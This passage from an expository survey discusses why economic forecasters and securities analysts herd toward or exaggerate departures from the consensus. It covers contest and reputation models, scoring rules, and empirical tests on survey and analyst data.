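This also explains why the consensus beats virtually every individual forecaster. In the publicity-only case, the average forecast is still 2%, with an expected squared error of 1.2, while the average forecaster's expected squared error is 2.4. If employers differ in what they pay for, those who reward publicity most will employ the outliers, because outliers lose less there when they are wrong.

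The assumption that forecasters have identical information looks extreme, and Ottaviani and Sørensen object that without private information there is no clear reason to reward accurate forecasters. Laster and colleagues accept that some differences of opinion are inevitable, but consider it a strength that their model doesn't need them. The two models are more similar than they look, because as private signals weaken in the Ottaviani and Sørensen contest, the spread of forecasts approaches the spread of the prior, which is the pattern in the third column.

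The two models differ on why a particular economist ends up at 4%. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest, her signal pointed in that direction, so her outlying forecast contains real information in exaggerated form. In the shared-information model, nothing determines which economist takes that position, so an outlying forecast contains no real information.

### Weighing the contest against reputation

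Real forecasters presumably want both the prize and a good reputation. Marinovic and colleagues give reputation a weight δ and the contest a weight 1 − δ, and write θ for the ratio δ/(1 − δ). A forecaster with θ = 0 cares only about the contest, and one with a very large θ cares only about her reputation. In one passage they label the pure contest θ = 1, which must be a slip, since by their definition θ = 1 means equal weights.

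With both precisions at 1, a forecaster in equilibrium moves from the prior mean toward her signal by the fraction

α = (√(5 − 4θ) − 1) / 2

| θ | Reputation's share of the total weight | Fraction moved toward the signal | Forecast after a signal of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.62 | 3.24 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.57 | 3.14 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.50 | 3 (honest) |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.37 | 2.73 |
| 0.75 | 43% | 0.21 | 2.41 |

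She exaggerates when θ is below 0.25 and herds when it is above. The fraction reaches zero at θ = 1. When θ is 1 or more, no equilibrium of this kind exists, and she makes vague statements, as she did when she cared only about her reputation.

At exactly 0.25, the two temptations cancel and she reports honestly, though she is still acting strategically. Marinovic and colleagues call this a knife-edge case. So honest forecasts would not prove that a forecaster had honest motives, and a forecaster with mixed motives may still report something quite close to what she believes.

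It would be wrong to read the table as saying that a forecaster can safely give a fifth of her attention to her reputation. In general, the honest point is

θ = tv / (2(t + v))

and the equilibrium disappears at t(t + v)/(2v). If the prior were three times as precise as the signal, these thresholds would be 0.375 and 0.67. If both bell curves were twice as wide, the honest point would fall to about 0.06. The model's reputational penalty is in squared points of growth, so the weight that cancels the contest depends on how uncertain growth is.

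The mixed model also shows why a weak result on the orthogonality test is hard to interpret. It can come from a forecaster who is nearly honest or from one whose forecasts reveal almost nothing. Forecasts have a positive covariance with their errors when θ is below 0.25 and a negative one when it is above. The negative covariance is strongest at about θ = 0.69 and then weakens, because the forecasts move so close to the prior that they vary little. The chapter's estimate puts actual economists on the contest side.

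### Forecasters who know how good they are

Even without a contest, concern for their reputation can make forecasters bold if they know how talented they are. An example shows how much clients could then learn from boldness alone.

Suppose half of all forecasters are able, with signals three times as precise as the prior, and the rest are weak, with signals a third as precise. Each knows which she is and reports honestly. The able ones move three quarters of the way from the prior mean to their signals, and the weak ones only a quarter. Their forecasts therefore scatter around 2% with standard deviations of about 0.87 and 0.5. Before anyone knows what growth will be, this is how likely a client should think it that a forecaster is able:

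| Published forecast | Probability that its author is able |
|---|---|
| 2% | 37% |
| 3% | 69% |
| 4% | 99% |

A weak forecaster who sees this table will want to publish something bolder than she believes. She is restrained because clients will later compare her forecast with actual growth. Prendergast and Stole (1996) had already modeled the same temptation in managers whose evaluators never learn the outcome.

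According to Marinovic and colleagues, whether forecasters exaggerate or stay conservative depends on the strength of the prior. If the public has only a vague idea of what to expect, able and weak forecasters both follow their signals closely, so a forecast far from the prior mean is little evidence of talent, and the incentive to be conservative prevails. If the prior is strong, only someone with very good information would honestly depart from it, so the incentive to exaggerate prevails. A strong prior therefore encourages boldness in forecasters who know their own ability, even though it encourages conformity in those who are unsure of it.

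Marinovic and colleagues credit Trueman with noticing, in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (1994), that extreme predictions suggest better information. The paper is better known for the opposite result, that analysts sometimes stay closer to prior expectations than their information warrants. Levy's *Anti-Herding and Strategic Consultation* (2004) applies the argument about extreme predictions to decision-makers who know their own ability. These decision-makers contradict public information and their advisers more often than they should, because following good advice doesn't prove talent. Some avoid consulting advisers even when the advice is free.

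Clients may also pay more for an expert who is the only able one available. Effinger and Polborn examined this possibility in *Herding and Anti-Herding* (2001), using two experts who speak in turn. The earlier made-up case of Ann and Ben, in which able forecasters all receive the same signal and the rest toss a coin, shows how much it changes. Ann has again forecast a boom. If clients take both forecasts at face value, this is the probability they will put on Ben being able and Ann not:

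| Ben's forecast | A boom follows | A slump follows |
|---|---|---|
| Boom, like Ann | 21% | 17% |
| Slump | 17% | 50% |

Whatever his signal, Ben now does best to contradict Ann, whereas he did best to copy her when he cared only about seeming able. Even if he also received a boom signal, which makes a boom 70% likely, forecasting a slump gives him an average of 27%, against 20% for agreeing. Effinger and Polborn find more generally that the expert who speaks second always opposes the first if being the only able one is valuable enough, and may herd if it isn't. If he always opposes or always copies, clients learn nothing about the economy from his forecast.

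### When the forecast is a probability

Some forecasters state the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as a recession. An employer can reward them for honesty with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster expects to do best by stating the probability she believes. Under a common one, the penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Ann believes a recession has a 70% chance, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.22 for saying 80%.

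A proper scoring rule no longer makes honesty a forecaster's best strategy if she also wants to score better than a rival. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* that she should then typically exaggerate her probabilities toward 0 or 1.

Suppose that beating Ben is worth 0.5 to Ann, on the same scale as the penalty. She thinks he is equally likely to state any probability from 0 to 100%, whether or not a recession is coming. She beats him if she states the higher probability and there is a recession, or if she states the lower one and there isn't.

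| Ann states | Chance of beating Ben | Value of that chance | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 58% | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 62% | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

She states 80%. By the same reasoning, she would state 20% if she believed 30%, 50% if she believed 50%, and zero if she believed anything below about 17%.

Lichtendahl and Winkler also show how a decision-maker can correct the reports for this. Someone who understood Ann's incentives could infer from her stated 80% that she believes 70%. A stated zero is harder to correct, since in this example it could stand for any belief between zero and 17%.

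An extreme probability in this sense is one far from 50%, whereas an exaggerated growth forecast is one far from the common expectation. For an unlikely event, these can lie in opposite directions. Suppose Ben puts the chance of a recession at 2%, as everyone else does, but Ann believes it is 10%. If she says 10%, she beats him only if there is a recession. If she says 1%, she beats him if there isn't one, which she thinks is 90% likely. To have the better chance of winning, she has to forecast below the consensus, even though she thinks a recession is more likely than the others do.

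The size of the field matters too. If 100 forecasters all believe 10% and care only about a shared prize, the reasoning of Laster and colleagues implies that 90 will say 0% and 10 will say 100%. Anyone who gave a number in between would lose to one of those groups, whatever happened. The average forecast would still match their shared belief of 10%.

### Selling certainty

All these contests pay out after the event. Clients often have to choose an adviser beforehand, when they can tell how sure she sounds but not whether she is right. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran three experiments on how this affects advisers trying to sell their advice.

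In one laboratory experiment, advisers competed for customers. In another, each adviser had a customer to herself. Advisers were overconfident in both, and their overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they had to compete. A further experiment found that competition had this effect even when some advisers were better than others.

*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a press report on Moore's research reposted by the investment blog Crossing Wall Street, outlines the task. Volunteers earned cash for guessing weights correctly. They preferred advice from a confident source and were willing to forgive a poor track record.

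This is a different distortion from the exaggeration in a growth contest. If the consensus forecast for growth is 2%, an economist who forecasts 2%, give or take a tenth of a point, is far too confident but still matches the consensus. The two distortions are harder to separate for a yes-or-no event, because a forecaster can sound surer of the outcome only by moving her probability toward 0 or 1.

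Customers outside this laboratory may be less easily impressed by confidence. Psychologists have proposed both that people take confidence as a sign of knowledge and that they turn against confident advisers who prove to be wrong. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) describe the research as mixed on whether people are more likely to follow an adviser who gives a single number or one who adds a range of uncertainty. They also point out that advisers, like other people, probably overrate their own accuracy, so some of their overconfidence is likely to be sincere. Van Zant (2021) asks whether advisers also deliberately express more confidence than people making private decisions. He notes that many researchers attribute the prevalence of overconfident advice partly to the people who seek it, because they fail to hold their advisers to account.

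## Do economic forecasters herd or exaggerate?

If the contest theory is right, forecasters whose employers gain most from publicity should deviate most from the consensus. Laster and colleagues tested this using 1,197 forecasts by 129 firms, taken from twenty December issues of *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. The forecasts were for US growth in the coming year, covering 1977 to 1996.

### Which employers' forecasters stray furthest

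They sorted the firms into six groups with help from the newsletter's editor. They expected industrial corporations to stay close to the consensus, because these firms use forecasts mainly for their own planning. They expected independent forecasters to stray furthest, because they need recognition to win clients, and banks, securities firms and econometric modelers to fall in between.

| Employer | Average distance from the consensus, in percentage points |
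|---|---|
| Industrial corporations | 0.37 |
| Banks | 0.41 |
| Econometric modelers | 0.43 |
| Other (government agencies, industry associations and so on) | 0.45 |
| Securities firms | 0.52 |
| Independent forecasters | 0.82 |

When deviations above and below the consensus could cancel, every group except "other" averaged within a tenth of a point of the consensus, so the independents were not simply optimists or pessimists.

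Distance from the consensus doesn't prove exaggeration, because better-informed forecasters' honest forecasts also stray further from it. But better information should also make forecasters more accurate, and the independent forecasters had the largest errors, so it can't explain their boldness. Self-selection might explain it, if economists with unorthodox models are more likely to leave a bank and set up on their own. Laster and colleagues call their evidence for strategic behaviour "necessarily indirect".

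The type of employer explains only 10% of the variation in distance, and the year being forecast explains about another 10%. The average distance was roughly 0.9 points in forecasts for 1982, a recession year, and 0.3 in forecasts for 1994, so a change in the spread of forecasts between periods may not reflect incentives. Laster and colleagues found the same ranking of employers after controlling for the year.

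They also compared the consensus with 38 firms that had long records. The consensus's typical error (root mean squared error) was 22% below the average firm's, and only one firm beat it over the whole period. Four firms beat it in the first decade and ten in the second, but none did in both. By luck alone, about one firm should have beaten it in both decades, so these records show no sign of lasting skill.

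Laster and colleagues mention but do not test a cruder route to publicity. Under their "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the card file on a journalist's desk, a reporter who wants a pessimist will phone someone known for pessimism, even if that person has never been right. Such a forecaster would depart from the consensus in the same direction every year. In their own model, by contrast, an unusual forecast benefits the forecaster only if it comes true at least occasionally.

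### Do forecasters grow bolder with age?

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that forecasters make more radical and significantly less accurate forecasts as they become older and more established. According to *The Numbers Game* (University of Chicago Magazine, 1996), an earlier version of the study used *Business Week*'s year-end forecasts from 1971 to 1992, which came from 118 economists and 15 econometric models. It found that growth forecasts strayed from the consensus by an extra 0.22 percentage points for each additional ten years of experience, which is a lot when growth is often only 2 or 3%.

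Lamont argued that age shouldn't matter if forecasters cared only about accuracy. If they care about reputation, age could matter in either direction. A young forecaster might make a few wild predictions to get noticed and then turn cautious, or might wait until she is established before taking risks. Since the theory allowed both patterns, finding one of them is fairly weak support for it. Older forecasters' loss of accuracy is better evidence, because it rules out greater knowledge as the reason they depart from the consensus.

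Age may not be the cause, however. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers. The increase in boldness was concentrated among 11 people who founded consulting firms named after themselves. Lamont's explanation was that "when you own your own firm, you just want publicity more". This agrees with the *Blue Chip* results for independents, but 11 people is a small sample.

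The pattern also bears on the disagreement over whether seniority makes experts bold or cautious. Lamont's older economists behaved like veterans who exaggerate because they are confident of their ability, not like Lukyanov and Vlasova's stars, who are cautious because they have too much reputation to lose. Marinovic and colleagues point out that the pattern also contradicts Prendergast and Stole's model, in which a manager starts out impetuous and becomes set in his ways. If the 11 founders account for most of the effect, though, it may be due more to owning a business than to being senior.

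Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's test on the Philadelphia Fed's survey and got conflicting results. Stark attributes the conflict to a difference in the surveys' methods. An obvious candidate is anonymity, since only the *Business Week* forecasters were named.

This explanation has two difficulties. Gemmi and Valchev's evidence suggests that respondents give the anonymous survey the same numbers they publish under their own names. And when Marinovic and colleagues compared the anonymous survey with a named one, the anonymous forecasts were more spread out, whereas anonymity should reduce the spread if forecasters exaggerate for publicity. They say this comparison needs more careful investigation.

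### Why a correct extreme forecast can be a bad sign

People remember the times when bold forecasters were spectacularly right. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. They derived this from a formal model and supported it with two laboratory experiments and data from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists.

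The running example, with its prior mean of 2% and equal precisions, illustrates this selection. Suppose half of forecasters are honest and half publish their raw signals. The table gives the chance that each kind of forecaster comes within a quarter of a percentage point of actual growth.

| Actual growth | Honest forecaster | Forecaster who reports her raw signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (an ordinary year) | 38% | 20% |
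| 4% (a boom) | 6% | 20% |

Honest forecasters rarely predict a boom this large. Someone who correctly predicted it has a 77% chance of being a raw-signal forecaster, and raw-signal forecasters have twice the expected squared error of honest ones over all years. A client who hires that person will therefore probably get worse forecasts than an honest forecaster would give.

The raw-signal forecasters in this example have the same information as the honest ones and do worse only because they ignore the prior. If everyone reported honestly and forecasters differed only in talent, the conclusion would reverse, because boldness would be a sign of ability. The independents and Lamont's veterans were both bolder and less accurate, so they look more like the forecasters in the table.

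### How much weight do forecasters give their own signals?

The studies of employers and age show which forecasters are bold, but they don't measure how far forecasts are from honest ones. Marinovic and colleagues tried to measure this by fitting their mixed model to 1,318 *Business Week* forecasts for the years 1972 to 2004. In that model, forecasters care about both winning a contest and their reputation.

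They used the variance of growth, the variance of the forecasts, and the covariance between the two to work out the quality of the signals and α, the fraction of the way from the prior mean to the signal that forecasts move.

1. Signals are right on average. If growth is one point above its mean, forecasts should therefore be α points above theirs. Dividing the covariance by the variance of growth gives α, which comes to about 0.27.
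2. Dividing the variance of the forecasts by α² gives the variance of the signals. Subtracting the variance of growth, about 4.9, leaves the variance of the noise, about 32.
3. The noise thus has 6.5 times the variance of growth, so the signals are very poor. An honest forecaster would give such a signal a weight of 1/(1 + 6.5), or 0.13.

Forecasters therefore gave their own signals twice as much weight as they should have. With a prior mean of 2% and a signal of 4%, an honest forecast would be 2.27%, but the *Business Week* economists would publish 2.54%. They exaggerated even though their forecasts varied less than growth did.

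The estimates imply that this exaggeration made forecasts much less accurate. In this model, giving a signal too much weight raises expected squared error as much as giving it too little by the same amount. A forecaster who doubles the honest weight therefore has the same expected squared error as one who ignores her signal. The table compares the estimate with three benchmarks calculated from the same precisions. As before, θ is the weight on reputation divided by the weight on the contest.

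| Forecaster | θ | Weight on her signal | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the contest | 0 | 0.32 | 5.53 |
| *Business Week* estimate | 0.005 | 0.27 | 4.89 |
| Reports honestly | 0.014 | 0.13 | 4.22 |
| Repeats the prior mean | – | 0 | 4.86 |

On these estimates, the economists would have been just as accurate if they had forecast average growth every year. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody in 1972 knew what growth would average over the next three decades.

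Marinovic and colleagues also estimate δ, reputation's share of the total weight, at about 0.005, and conclude that forecasters care mostly about the contest. That conclusion fits their estimates, but the small δ isn't evidence for it. The model's reputational penalty is in squared percentage points of growth, so the size of δ depends on the units. If they had recorded 3% growth as 0.03 instead of 3, the same forecasts would have produced a δ of 0.98.

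The two temptations cancel when θ equals tv/(2(t + v)), which is about 0.014 for the *Business Week* data. The estimated θ of 0.005 is about a third of that, so reputation offsets some of the exaggeration that a pure contest would produce, but not nearly enough to make forecasts honest. Even this offset is uncertain, because the estimate of δ is only 1.6 times its standard error, and the data don't rule out that these forecasters cared only about the contest.

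The model makes some strong assumptions. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that growth in one year is not really independent of growth in the next, and that forecasters may change their strategy as their reputations develop. They also assume that all forecasters start from the same prior, and suspect that their estimate of exaggeration would be too high if priors differed. Forecasters who sincerely overrate their own signals would produce the same data as forecasters who exaggerate deliberately.

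They report that the gap between 0.27 and 0.13 is statistically significant, but note that this result also assumes the observations are independent. The same surprises affect everyone who forecasts a given year, so 1,318 forecasts of 33 years contain much less evidence than 1,318 independent forecasts would.

The model also fits the data poorly in a way the paper doesn't discuss. Its estimates imply that forecasts for the same year should have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, but the average in the data is 0.84. The forecasters moved together from year to year much more than the model allows, presumably because they were reacting to the same news. Because the model keeps the prior fixed for all 33 years, it has to treat that news as if it reached each forecaster privately. Some of the measured exaggeration may therefore be shared error, which would be poor evidence for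 a contest, since contestants try to make their forecasts differ from one another's.

### Why different tests give different answers

Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, argues that common tests can find herding or exaggeration where there is none. He reasons that forecasts may differ partly because of noise, his term for anything in a forecast that doesn't make it more accurate.

Suppose a forecaster ignores everyone else's forecasts. The others all expect growth of 2%, but she publishes 3% this quarter for no good reason and returns to 2% the next. One common test, which looks at how forecasters revise their numbers, counts her as herding because she started above the consensus and then moved toward it. Another test, which looks at errors, counts her as exaggerating because she was above the consensus and growth turned out lower than she had forecast.

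Forecasters who learn slowly can also fail these tests. Someone who updates her forecast only occasionally, or who sees the state of the economy only through unreliable signals, would improve her forecast by looking at the consensus. Even if she never looks at it, her later forecasts will tend to follow the consensus, as an imitator's would.

Clements applied the tests to individual members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using their quarterly forecasts of US output growth and inflation from 1981 to 2013. The version based on forecast errors strongly suggested exaggeration. But he judged that noise or imperfect information better explained the results as a whole, and concluded that they offered little evidence of either herding or exaggeration.

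That conclusion is compatible with the *Business Week* estimate, because Clements defines herding and anti-herding more narrowly, as forecasters responding to each other's forecasts. If a forecaster gives too much weight to her own signal, he treats the excess as noise, whatever her reason. Ottaviani and Sørensen's contestants overweight their own signals in this way, without seeing a rival's forecast before they publish. Clements's results are therefore evidence against copying and deliberate contradiction, but not against the exaggeration that a contest produces.

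Clements's earlier paper, *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?* (2015), shows that the answer can also change with the time left until the outcome. It applied an error-based test to forecasts of growth and inflation for whole calendar years. Forecasters tended to exaggerate at every horizon except the shortest, where they tended to herd. The mixed model of contest and reputation predicts the reverse if forecasters' motives stay the same. As the end of the year approaches, both the prior and the signals become more precise, so it takes more concern for reputation to cancel the contest's incentive to exaggerate. If forecasters ever exaggerate, they should therefore do so late in the year. Either their motives change with the horizon, or the pattern has some other cause.

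Forecasters also exaggerate outside the United States and when predicting things other than growth. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann examined more than 20,000 forecasts of housing starts in Canada, Japan and the United States over more than 20 years. They were looking for herding, which might have helped explain housing booms and collapses, but found anti-herding instead.

Laster and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Ehrbeck and Waldmann of forecasts of the US Treasury bill rate. When a forecaster's prediction was 10 hundredths of a percentage point further above the previous month's consensus, her error rose by 5.6 to 7.9 hundredths on average. So more than half of a typical departure from the consensus was a mistake. An honest forecaster's departures should not predict her errors. Exaggeration or, by Clements's argument, noise could produce such a correlation.

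The results also depend on the period studied. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, Eva and Winkler (2023) tested whether patterns in past forecast errors could have improved later forecasts, and found that often they could not. If forecasters exaggerated by a steady amount, anyone could make their forecasts more accurate by pulling them back toward the prior by that amount. Eva and Winkler's results suggest that many such corrections would have failed because the relationships were unstable. There were some exceptions, notably interest rate forecasts that were wrong in the same direction on average.

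Studies may differ partly because forecasting errors become apparent sooner for some variables than for others. Pons-Novell investigated publicity-seeking and herding among professional forecasters in *Strategic bias, herding behaviour and economic forecasts* (2003), then reported evidence from the Livingston Survey in *Behavioural biases among interest rate forecasters?* (2004) that forecasters are less likely to behave strategically when others can check their accuracy easily and quickly. Laster and colleagues had similarly predicted that forecasters would put more emphasis on accuracy for variables that bear directly on investments, such as interest rates and exchange rates. But the Treasury bill forecasts don't fit this idea well, because the rate is public every day and forecasters who departed from the consensus were still mostly wrong to do so.

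## Do securities analysts herd, and do their careers reward it?

Securities analysts leave a better record for researchers than economists do. Companies announce their profits regularly, so an analyst's errors soon become known. The commercial database I/B/E/S stores the forecasts and employers of thousands of analysts, so researchers can follow one analyst's forecasts for years and see what happened to her job.

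### What a bold forecast costs a newcomer

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, tested whether departing from the consensus hurts analysts' careers. Because some companies are much harder to predict than others, Hong and colleagues ranked analysts against others covering the same company. Suppose eight analysts forecast a company's profit. The one furthest from the consensus scores 100 for boldness, the next scores 86, and so on down to 0 for the one closest to it. An analyst's boldness is her average score over the companies she covers, and her accuracy score is calculated the same way. They counted an analyst as having lost her job when her forecasts stopped appearing in the database.

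Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over bold forecasts, which strayed from the consensus, even after Hong and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

Newcomers also stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to publish early, and revised their forecasts more often. This could reflect caution, or it could reflect weaker information, which should keep even an honest forecaster close to the consensus. The extra penalty for boldness is better evidence of pressure to conform, because differences in accuracy don't explain it.

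The measure of job loss is weak because it counts analysts who vanished from the database, and Hong and colleagues considered it a remote possibility that they had left for something better. Cen, Ornthanalai and Schiller (2017), in *Navigating Wall Street*, looked up analysts who vanished between 2007 and 2013 on LinkedIn and similar sites. Of the 1,825 whose careers they could trace, 587, or 32%, had gone to hedge funds, mutual funds and other institutions that invest money. Many analysts want such jobs. Those who got them had been no less accurate than the analysts who stayed, and were much more junior than the average analyst. Bolder analysts were also more likely to make this move than to stay.

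Some of the young, bold analysts who seemed to lose their jobs may therefore have been hired away. This is less of a problem for the older data, since investment funds offered fewer jobs then. When Cen and colleagues excluded analysts who had moved to investing institutions, the link between inaccuracy and leaving became stronger. But that result concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the penalty for boldness is real.

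### Bold analysts are more accurate

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, classified a forecast as bold if it was above both the analyst's own previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and as herding otherwise. Analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger brokerage house, and less likely if they followed many industries.

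Analysts' bold forecasts were also more accurate. Among economists, Lamont's veterans and the independent consultants were bolder and less accurate, so boldness seems to be a better sign of ability in analysts than in economists. But accurate forecasters can still exaggerate, as the contestants in the running example did while losing little accuracy.

Clement and Tse also found that herding revisions were more closely related to the analyst's remaining error than bold ones were. Suppose an analyst raises her profit forecast from $1.80 a share to $1.90 when the consensus is $2, and profits after such revisions average $1.95. Her revision was in the right direction but too small. Clement and Tse conclude that bold forecasts incorporate analysts' private information more completely. But their label "herding" is too broad, because it covers both analysts who honestly move toward their colleagues'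 forecasts after learning something from them and analysts who are afraid to disagree.

According to Marinovic and colleagues, Clarke and Subramanian (2006) found that forecasters with the best and worst records are bolder than those in the middle. This makes sense if a mistake does little harm to a forecaster whose reputation is either very strong or already poor.

Culture may also affect herding. *Examining Financial Analyst Herding Behavior in Collectivistic versus Individualistic Countries* cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues, who found that US analysts with family roots in collectivistic cultures herd more. These analysts work in the same job market as their colleagues, so career incentives probably don't fully explain the difference.

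### Employers also reward optimism

Hong and Kubik studied analysts' moves between brokerage houses and found a different kind of reward, for optimism. Analysts who most often forecast above the consensus were 38% less likely than others of similar accuracy to move to a less prestigious house, and 90% more likely to move to a more prestigious one. They give the example of Merrill Lynch, where Jonathan Cohen valued technology stocks with traditional models. After he left, his replacement was Henry Blodget, who was happy to accept companies' own optimistic projections.

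Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, to the careers of analysts who covered companies whose shares their own bank had helped to sell. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock market boom of 1996 to 2000 than in the decade before. The evidence for these differences is statistically weaker than the evidence for the main result.

Optimism of this kind differs from both herding and exaggeration because an optimist's forecasts are too high whether her news is good or bad. Analysts also don't always gain by staying optimistic right up to the announcement. Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts who began with optimistic forecasts and ended with pessimistic ones were less likely to be fired. They suggest that this pattern gets analysts better access to a company's managers, who like a high forecast early on and a target they can beat at the end.

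Analysts who cover banks show the same pattern toward possible employers. In *Career concerns of banking analysts*, Horton, Wu and Serafeim found that these analysts made a relatively optimistic first forecast of the year and a relatively pessimistic last one for banks that might one day hire them, but not for other banks. The pattern became stronger after the Global Settlement of 2003, in which US regulators tried to separate analysts' research from their employers' investment-banking business.

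Any test for herding therefore has to work even if analysts are too optimistic on average.

### How often a forecast overshoots

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a test for herding. It measures how often forecasts above the consensus turn out too high and how often forecasts below it turn out too low, then averages the two frequencies. Honest forecasts should be too high as often as too low, whichever side of the consensus they fall on, so the average should be 50%. Herding lowers the average, and exaggerating differences from the consensus raises it.

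Suppose the analyst in the running example forecasts a company's profit in dollars per share instead of growth in per cent. She treats the consensus of $2 as her prior. Whatever her signal, profit has a standard deviation of about $0.71 around her honest forecast.

| Habit | Forecast after signal 4 | Chance it is too high | Forecast after signal 0 | Chance it is too low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
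| Honest | 3 | 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Herding halfway to the consensus | 2.5 | 24% | 1.5 | 24% | 24% |
| Exaggerating by half a dollar | 3.5 | 76% | 0.5 | 76% | 76% |
| Always half a dollar too optimistic | 3.5 | 76% | 1.5 | 24% | 50% |

The optimist fails both halves of the test, but the two failures cancel out. The same happens if an unforeseen recession lowers every company's profit by half a dollar. Honest forecasts are then half a dollar too high, like the optimist's, and the average is still 50%. The test also counts only whether a forecast was too high or too low, so a few very large errors can't dominate the result.

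The test works only if the analyst could see the consensus before she published. Suppose a large group of honest analysts publish at the same moment, and a researcher compares each forecast with the group's average. Forecasts above the average would overshoot 75% of the time, because the average contains information that no single analyst had, so honest analysts would look like extreme exaggerators. The test therefore suits securities analysts, who publish on different days, better than economists who answer a survey at the same time.

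Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts exaggerate. Chen and Jiang (2006), whose work Marinovic and colleagues summarise, reached the same conclusion with a version of the orthogonality test, which checked whether an analyst's errors were related to the gap between her forecast and the consensus. Zitzewitz's (2001) model, which Marinovic and colleagues also discuss, assumes that forecasters know how precise their information is. That knowledge gives them a reason to be bold, as in the earlier example of able and weak forecasters.

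Neither test shows why analysts overshoot. An analyst who looks at the consensus but underrates what her colleagues know will move too far from it, even if she doesn't want to stand out.

### Recommendations and share prices

Jegadeesh and Kim (2010) came to the opposite conclusion about recommendations to buy, hold or sell. They compared how share prices reacted when an analyst changed her recommendation toward the consensus and when she moved away from it. Emory Business gives the average price changes, after allowing for normal returns:

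| Change in recommendation | Toward the consensus | Away from the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | +1.75% | +2.15% |
| Downgrade | −2.4% | −4% |

Prices moved more when analysts departed from their peers' views, especially with bad news. This fits herding, because analysts who are reluctant to disagree probably have strong evidence when they do, so investors should take notice. If analysts exaggerated their disagreements, investors should discount them.

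Investors could react less to an analyst who moves toward the consensus even if she is honest, because she is repeating an opinion that other analysts have already published and that is already partly reflected in the price. The test also relies on investors understanding analysts' habits, whereas Bernhardt and colleagues compared forecasts with actual profits.

Both findings could be right. Recommendations are more prone to information cascades than numerical forecasts are, so the same analyst might exaggerate her profit forecast and follow her colleagues' recommendations. However, Jegadeesh and Kim found that all-star analysts herded as much as the others, which fits poorly with the idea that career worries cause herding, since all-stars should have less to fear.

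Rountree's *Balancing Act* studies unaffiliated analysts, who have less access to private information about the companies they cover. Herding made their forecasts more accurate, but the market reacted less to those forecasts. These analysts seem to be learning from better-informed colleagues. If moving toward the consensus makes a forecast more accurate, the analyst may be doing what an honest forecaster should. She may still be worse off, because forecasts that don't move prices bring her employer less trading business.

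### Why analysts agree with each other more than with the outcome

The most striking evidence that analysts herd comes from *Experts' earning forecasts* (Guedj and Bouchaud, 2005), which examined forecasts for companies in the United States, the eurozone, Britain and Japan from 1987 to 2004. The typical forecast error was 3 to 10 times the spread of forecasts among analysts. When forecasting a year ahead, analysts did no better than someone who assumed that profits would be the same as last year.

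Guedj and Bouchaud argue that rational analysts' forecasts would differ from one another about as much as they differ from the outcome. They reject the explanation that analysts agree because they all have the same information, because such large errors show that the information was ambiguous. They write that the gap between the analysts' disagreement and their error "can only be explained by a copy-cat mechanism".

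Forecasts that are close together and far from the truth don't show that analysts copied each other, because ambiguous information can mislead them all in the same direction. If a company's managers give every analyst the same misleading guidance, for example, the forecasts will be similar and wrong even if each analyst works independently.

Poor private information has a similar effect. In Marinovic and colleagues' reply, forecasts can vary little while errors vary a lot, without any herding, if private signals are imprecise compared with the uncertainty about the outcome. Honest forecasts then stay close to the shared prior and miss together when it is wrong. With an honest forecaster's weights, the ratio of typical error to spread is

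√(1 + v/t)

where *v* is the precision of the prior and *t* that of the signal.

A shock that hits after forecasts are published also increases everyone's error without affecting the spread. Marinovic and colleagues credit Keane and Runkle with suggesting that such shocks could explain why analysts' errors are correlated. The table shows how large the ratio can become in the profit example. In every row, the prior has precision 1 and no analyst copies another.

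| Analysts | Spread of forecasts | Typical error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish raw signals with a precision of 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 1.0 |
| Honest, signals with a precision of 1 | $0.50 | $0.71 | 1.4 |
| Honest, signals with 6.5 times the variance of the prior | $0.34 | $0.93 | 2.7 |
| The same, plus a later shock with a standard deviation of $1.40 | $0.34 | $1.68 | 4.9 |

The 6.5 comes from the estimate for *Business Week*'s economists. With signals that poor, honest forecasters almost reach the bottom of Guedj and Bouchaud's range, and adding a common shock puts them well inside it. Guedj and Bouchaud's comparison with last year's profits suggests that analysts' information was that poor.

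Guedj and Bouchaud expect a ratio of 1 from rational analysts, but that ratio appears only in the first row, where analysts ignore the prior and exaggerate. The *Business Week* economists also show that a high ratio doesn't rule out exaggeration. Their errors had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which is 2.4 times the average spread of 0.84 among their forecasts for a given year. That looks like herding by Guedj and Bouchaud's standard, yet Marinovic and colleagues estimate that these economists gave their own signals twice the weight that honest forecasting would.

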